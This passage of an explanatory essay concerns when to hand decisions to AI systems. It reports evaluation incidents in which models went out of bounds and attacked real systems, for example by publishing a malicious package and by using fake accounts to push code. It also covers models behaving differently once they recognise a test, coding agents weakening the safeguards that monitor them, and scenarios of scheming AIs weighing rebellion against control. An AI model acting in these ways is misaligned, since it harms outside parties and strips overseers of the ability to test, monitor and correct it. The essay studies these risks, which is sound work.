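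An AI system's record may not carry over to its successor either. In simulations run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two of the company's earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt.

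### Tests that look like the real task

A principal can test a decider before using it, instead of waiting for a record to build up. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that safety testing in simulated environments assumes that the AI can't tell a simulation from the real world. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) examine what a principal can achieve if she can't restrict or punish the AI but can simulate the task and prevent the AI from knowing whether it is in a test.

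For example, suppose a hostile AI faces nine tests and then the real task. All ten look the same, and it remembers nothing from one to the next. It can therefore only choose a single probability *q* of betraying her each time. She uses it for the real task only if it passes every test, so the chance that it betrays her there is

*q*(1 − *q*)⁹.

This is at most 0.039, when *q* is 0.1. With a higher *q*, the AI usually fails a test, and with a lower one, it usually behaves well in the real task too. If the principal again starts with a 0.9 chance that the AI is friendly, she can now accept a possible loss of up to about 240 times the gain, instead of nine times. With 99 tests, the limit is about 2,500 times.

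Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who commits to a testing plan can screen out a misaligned AI, or discipline its behaviour, as well as she likes by adding tests. Tests can still screen out misaligned AIs if the AI has partial information about whether the task is real. They can also do so if she can't commit to a plan, but then testing helps only if she can obscure which tasks are real.

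In the example, if the AI recognised 90 of 100 tests, it would behave well in those, and only the other ten would be informative. If it always knew when the task was real, no number of tests would help, and the limit would return to nine times the gain. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to limit the harm from an AI that may be aligned or hostile by controlling its information and discretion, rather than by trying to detect whether it is hostile.

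### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail.

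The four incidents involved seven test runs. In each run, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a cybersecurity exercise. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

These incidents don't fit Sobel's account of an enemy waiting for the right moment to act. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the environment was real. Mythos 5 clearly identified signs of the real internet in only 1% of its steps, but separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

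Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

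Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious, but they had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. But a scan of about 481 million transcripts from Anthropic's models found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four. Models can therefore have an almost spotless overall record and still fail often in one unusual kind of situation.

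A single success can be just as misleading. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, but when researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. The simulated rates are also hard to interpret, because the program running the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show what they would do in a real system.

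The incidents also show that a track record includes only the failures someone has noticed. Earlier in the year, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That reason still holds, but an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic discovered this only months later. Anthropic cited the incidents in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

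AISI had its own incident that July, in a cybersecurity test that deliberately allowed internet access. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the worst case involved fake accounts pressuring a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but caused no real-world harm.

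Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was a simulation.

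### Models that recognise tests

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, which made it harder to tell whether it was aligned or only acting that way for an evaluator. Later models seem to be even better at recognising tests.

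cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from Anthropic's automated audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice. They found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

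A model that recognises a test may behave better, which is the usual worry, or worse, as in the 2026 incidents, where models used the belief that nothing was real to justify behaving worse. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

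Suppose a model recognises 43% of its tests as tests and misbehaves in 5% of all its tests. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, it must misbehave in about 8.8% of the others. If it misbehaves only when it recognises a test, the rate in the others is zero. If real use resembles the tests it doesn't recognise, its rate of misbehaviour in use could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 8.8%. Measuring misbehaviour separately in recognised and unrecognised tests would narrow this range.

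Even a good track record would not rule out a model that waits for a decision important enough to be worth a betrayal. When UK AISI tested three Claude models for sabotage of research, it found none, but cautioned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In later tests, UK AISI again found no model that started sabotage unprompted. When it placed models in the middle of sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

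## What does this imply for handing decisions to AI systems?

AI developers already leave many decisions to their own systems, usually one kind of task at a time. For example, OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers where these agents speed up research and where their performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve finished models. A general permission to do "research tasks" would therefore include work that the agents usually fail to do without help.

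A higher success rate doesn't always make a task safer to hand over. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and she can check an agent's attempt in half an hour. If she redoes the task whenever the agent fails, delegating saves her 15 minutes on average even at a 25% success rate. Now suppose she can't recognise failures and accepts whatever the agent does. She saves three hours each time, but even at a 79% success rate she loses time overall if an unnoticed failure sets her back more than about 14 hours. A missed fault in a training run could easily set her back more than that.

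Success rates also depend on what people choose to delegate. Unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If agents succeed at 70% of debugging tasks and 20% of design tasks, raising the share of debugging from a tenth to a half would lift overall success from 25% to 45% even if the agents did not improve. The principal needs the success rate for the kind of task she wants to delegate, and she needs to update it often. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

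People at OpenAI still make the decisions that are hardest to check. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), they set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output of OpenAI's AI agents. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

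The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although they thought an agent had helped with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in ideas. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) concludes from early results on a new test, InnovationEval, that AI can't yet automate AI research.

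Checking can be a lot of work even when a question has a definite right answer. In October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge in AI research could create a similar checking burden.

Some tasks also affect how well people can check an agent's other work. OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. A principal who lets an agent edit code should therefore exclude the code that monitors the agent, no matter how good the agent's record is on ordinary edits. Anthropic describes a more careful arrangement, in which its model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

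### How much weight to give an AI's answer

The engineer sees Claude's proposal before deciding, so she has to weigh it against her own judgement. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term "AI Preemptionism" for the view that a sufficiently reliable AI's answer should replace her own reasons. If the AI is right more often than she is, mixing in her own opinion will tend to make her less accurate.

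Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no medical question correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 79% of the time. If the doctor sides with herself in half of these disagreements, she is right 80% of the time overall, compared with 90% if she always follows the AI.

Lange objects that users may assume a successful AI has already considered everything they know. An opaque system also gives them few signs that it has gone wrong, and a doctor who drops her own reasons for an unexplained verdict is left without any. Lange therefore treats the AI's answer as one reason among others. The user should defer by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference in four cases:

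- The question is outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the AI may not have considered.

The last case can reverse the result in the example. If the doctor has a test result that the AI never saw, and such results are right 95% of the time, the AI is right in only 32% of the cases where it disagrees with the test, so she should follow the test.

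Lange's position depends on users recognising these exceptions. A doctor who thinks she has special evidence whenever she disagrees will do worse than one who always defers. Lange also expects the approach to preserve human skills, because users have to stay alert to the AI's mistakes. But a doctor who defers in nearly every case gets little practice at diagnosing patients herself. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the conditions for this kind of authority, and thinks narrow, clinically validated tools for medical imaging come close.

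### Being at an AI's mercy and letting it decide

A person can keep making the decisions and still depend on an AI not to harm her. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, calls this a "trust-handoff". For example, a programmer might decide how her software should work but have an AI write code that she couldn't check for deliberate security flaws. In a "decision-handoff", the AI makes the choices, even if a person formally approves them. The draft compares this to a child king who has formal authority but relies on a Grand Vizier, so that studying the vizier is the way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

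An AI might deserve trust and still not be a good choice to make the decisions. The draft gives the example of a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate who never lies to the board and always obeys its orders might still have different values from the board or a different attitude to risk.

Suppose the nonprofit serves 10,000 people, and an expansion is equally likely to triple that number or force the organisation to close. An executive who hides nothing from the board but cares only about the average number served expects 15,000 and expands. The board values serving 10,000 people at 10, serving 30,000 at 18 and closing at 0. Expansion is therefore worth 9 to the board on average, so it loses 1 by deferring to the executive.

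Leaving every decision to someone with different values requires near-perfect alignment, so honesty alone can't justify it. But honesty makes limited deference much safer. If the board forbids any gamble that might close the organisation, an honest executive will respect that limit and report when a decision falls under it, while a dishonest one might disguise the gamble or find a way round the rule.

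A commenter on the draft finds the idea of a trust-handoff unclear, because a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet shareholders don't usually think they have handed over trust. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is and whether power lies with one AI or many competing ones. This would distinguish a single AI that could seize control alone from several AIs that could do so only by colluding. Another commenter points out that a president who bases every decision on an AI's briefings may in effect have handed those decisions to the AI.

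The AI Futures Project expects powerful organisations to trust AIs too early but delegate decisions to them too late. They might let AIs run their own data centres and improve themselves while a person still approves routine choices that the AIs would make better. People would then bear much of the risk of a handover while missing many of its benefits. But the draft acknowledges that such a period could make sense if the AIs, like the honest executive, were trustworthy but had different long-term goals.

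### Letting AIs take over AI safety

AI safety researchers face a much larger version of this choice when they consider leaving their own work to AIs. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that would do almost all the work of aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. It argues that refusing to defer will become uncompetitive as AIs improve, and that controlling them will eventually become infeasible. Developers could start by deferring on only some tasks. For example, people might continue to set strategy until a later AI could do it well.

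Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. It expects such AIs to be easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming (secretly working against their developers). It also thinks waiting for a faster AI would save little time, because people would need months to prepare for the handover anyway.

The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect if they made their successors better aligned and wiser. Redwood Research uses the term "Basin of Good Deference" for the starting points from which this works. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with a flaw of size *x* produces a successor with a flaw of size 2*x*². A flaw of 0.4 would shrink to 0.32, then 0.20, then 0.08, while a flaw of 0.6 would grow to 0.72, then 1.04. If developers can't measure the first AI's flaws precisely, they may not know whether those flaws will shrink or grow in its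 successors. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach.

Redwood Research tentatively estimates that AIs given a good start, and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats, would have over a 90% chance of managing the risks. The estimate mostly sets aside the possibility that the first AIs are scheming, and it assumes that developers have dealt with anything else that would make tests very misleading, including AIs that behave differently because they recognise a test. This is a demanding assumption, because current models often recognise tests. If there were a 70% chance that developers met it, and then a 70% chance of a good start, the chance of success by this route would be about 44%.

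Even if the AIs were honest, developers would have to predict how well they would do tasks that nobody could check and that were too dangerous to try. The AIs' safety work might also fall behind their capabilities work. Redwood Research says that keeping successors safe could take anywhere from negligible effort to ten times the effort of making them more capable. A month's lead would help much more if the effort were negligible.

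Developers could try to hand over decisions in small steps. An AI that reliably does three months of an expert's work might build and check one that does six months' work, which would do the same for its successor. Seven doublings would reach 32 years. The developers couldn't control the last AI, but they would have some reason to trust it if every earlier AI had done its job. If each of the seven steps had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole chain would have a 70% chance, or 93% if each step had a 99% chance. But the steps would be far from independent if every AI inherited the same flaw.

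The first step still depends on people, who disagree about which safety arguments are sound. If they train an AI on their verdicts, it may learn to produce arguments that persuade them, including bad ones. If they catch it deceiving them and train it to stop, it may learn to hide the deception better. They could instead use a test for deception only to choose between training methods. The AI would then get no direct feedback on how to pass the test, although repeated selection could still favour AIs that evade it.

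Redwood Research doesn't think disagreement among experts rules out a handover. It names several prominent researchers who disagree widely and thinks AIs with the judgement of any one of them would probably be good enough, even if some mistakes made the work several times slower. This is plausible if most mistakes only waste time, but less reassuring if experts disagree about which mistakes would be fatal.

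### Letting AIs answer moral questions

Redwood Research wants people to keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how the world should be governed. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, writing as a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AIs should eventually settle these questions too. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs could become more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions, and quick enough to manage very fast technological change. The post also argues that these AIs should revise their values in response to moral arguments, because locking in today's human values could make today's moral errors permanent.

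Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one run on the correct view, and that a world guided by no moral view would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Bentham's Bulldog expects something like the unguided world if there is no handover, which would mean less than 1% of the value of a world run on the correct view.

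The argument depends heavily on these guesses. Suppose a successful handover is worth 100, a failed one is worth 0 and keeping human control is worth 1. Even a 2% chance of success would then make the handover worthwhile. The chance would have to be above 50% if keeping human control were worth 50, or if it were worth 1 but a failed handover were worth −100.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that before we hand decisions to AIs, they should show strong evidence of alignment, an aptitude for philosophy, a willingness to revise their values, coherent preferences, great intelligence and a good record on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that current AIs lack coherent preferences.

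The weakest premise is probably that reflection would lead these AIs towards better values. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers could admire an AI's reasoning without knowing whether its conclusions were right. The principal also couldn't predict the future values of the AI she deferred to, since its willingness to change them is part of its appeal.

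Whether she should want this depends on what she values. If she wants whatever she would favour after ideal reflection, a good enough AI might serve her better than she could serve herself. If she thinks it matters that people govern themselves, she loses something even when every decision is excellent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that on many plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them, and that the default future might deny rights to vast numbers of digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which current human values govern the nearby region of space and AIs use more distant resources to create as much value as possible.

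### When the alternatives look worse

A principal might hand over decisions to an AI she doubts because she expects even worse results otherwise. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of an arms race that is close to becoming a world war. Redwood Research thinks full deference is probably the best strategy if developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time, though it would much prefer that they had more time. It warns that deferring may still be extremely risky when it becomes the better option.

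If an AI has a 50% chance of handling a crisis well and people have only a 30% chance, the principal should let the AI handle it. But this conclusion depends on the estimate for people, which in turn depends on the options she considers. Suppose developers could also try to agree on a slowdown. An agreement would raise the chance of a good outcome to 80%, while a failed attempt would leave it at 30%. Trying would then be better than deferring if it had more than a 40% chance of success.

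She may also be able to wait and learn more. If further testing would show for certain whether the AI was safe, she could hand over the decisions if it was and keep them otherwise. Her chance of a good outcome would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%. Waiting would be worthwhile if the risk of disaster while she waited were below 23%. If she could learn nothing from the tests, she would run that risk for no benefit.

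A reversible handover offers some of the same protection. Her chance would again be 65% if she could hand over now and always take the decisions back from a bad AI in time, and 50% if she could never take them back. But an AI that wanted to keep its power would resist, so a handover may be hardest to reverse when reversing it matters most. Honest mistakes are easier to undo, unless people have lost the skills to take over again.

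People may also hand decisions to AIs because the handover is irreversible. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that the United States and China might want AIs to enforce an agreement because neither government trusts the other to keep its word. Such AIs would be useful partly because neither side could change their instructions later, just as a central banker is useful partly because society can't easily overrule them. Both countries would therefore need to be very sure of the AIs before the handover.

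Whether a developer should defer to its own AI may depend on its rivals, because the alternative it fears may be a rival deferring to theirs. Suppose each of two developers sees a 50% chance of a good outcome if it defers to its own AI, whatever the other does. Each sees a 70% chance if neither defers and a 30% chance if only the other does. Each should then keep its decisions if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If each expects the other to defer, both will defer, although both would prefer that neither did. An enforceable agreement not to defer could make both better off, even if neither AI improved.

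Some people in the industry want such limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* reports that Pachocki has also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

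OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can slow down, but that a partial slowdown may achieve less than it appears to. After a security incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra fell by 59%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the fall. A principal who counts on a slowdown as her alternative to deferring should therefore check which work it would reduce and whether other work would increase in its place.

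One commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* refuses to treat a large handover to doubtful AIs as reasonable, and urges people not to normalise trusting untrustworthy AIs just because someone will probably do it. Refusing can make sense even for someone who compares outcomes, because in the example with two developers, a credible refusal by one gives the other a reason to hold back. The argument is weakest when rivals would go ahead regardless, since refusing then leaves the first developer with a 30% chance instead of 50%. Another commenter thinks it could well be right to give up control while there is still a serious chance that the AIs are scheming.

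### Giving an AI what it wants when that is cheap

A developer might also improve the odds by satisfying some of an AI's unintended preferences, if they are easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want high scores from the program that grades its work. If it can get those scores only by producing work that looks good, it has a reason to hide flaws. The developer could instead promise it a high score on every task unless someone catches it undermining human control, and add a small bonus for good work.

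Suppose the AI values a perfect score at 1 and expects 0.4 from working honestly under the usual arrangement. If a successful rebellion would give it 1 and a failed one would give it 0, it will rebel when it thinks the chance of success is above 40%. Suppose the developer then promises it 0.95 for cooperating, and it is 90% sure that the developer will keep the promise. Cooperating is now worth about 0.86 to it, so it will rebel only if it thinks the chance of success is above about 86%. The promise reduces the harm that the AI's preferences are likely to do, without changing those preferences.

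Giving an AI the same score for nearly any honest attempt is most attractive for work that people can't check well, such as safety research. An AI that is sure of its score has less reason to make weak research look convincing, but it may also try less hard. The developer can measure any loss of effort on tasks with known answers before relying on the arrangement elsewhere.

The promise works much less well if the AI also has ambitions that would take a lot to satisfy. If it valued control over its developer at 10, in addition to the perfect score, it would rebel whenever its chance of success was above about 8%. Giving it the promised score could even make matters worse, because an AI that no longer had to work for its scores could work on its larger aims instead. The developer therefore needs evidence about all of the AI's important preferences, including any it has reason to conceal.

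Even an AI's easily satisfied preferences may be difficult to discover. A developer can offer the AI a choice between a certain reward and a gamble, and promise to carry out whichever it picks. But the AI's choices may change with the wording or the task, and it may suspect that the offer is only a test. To give the AI a reason to believe such promises, the developer has to keep them consistently, including in experiments. A much more capable AI might be so confident of taking control that even a promise it fully believed would not deter it from trying.
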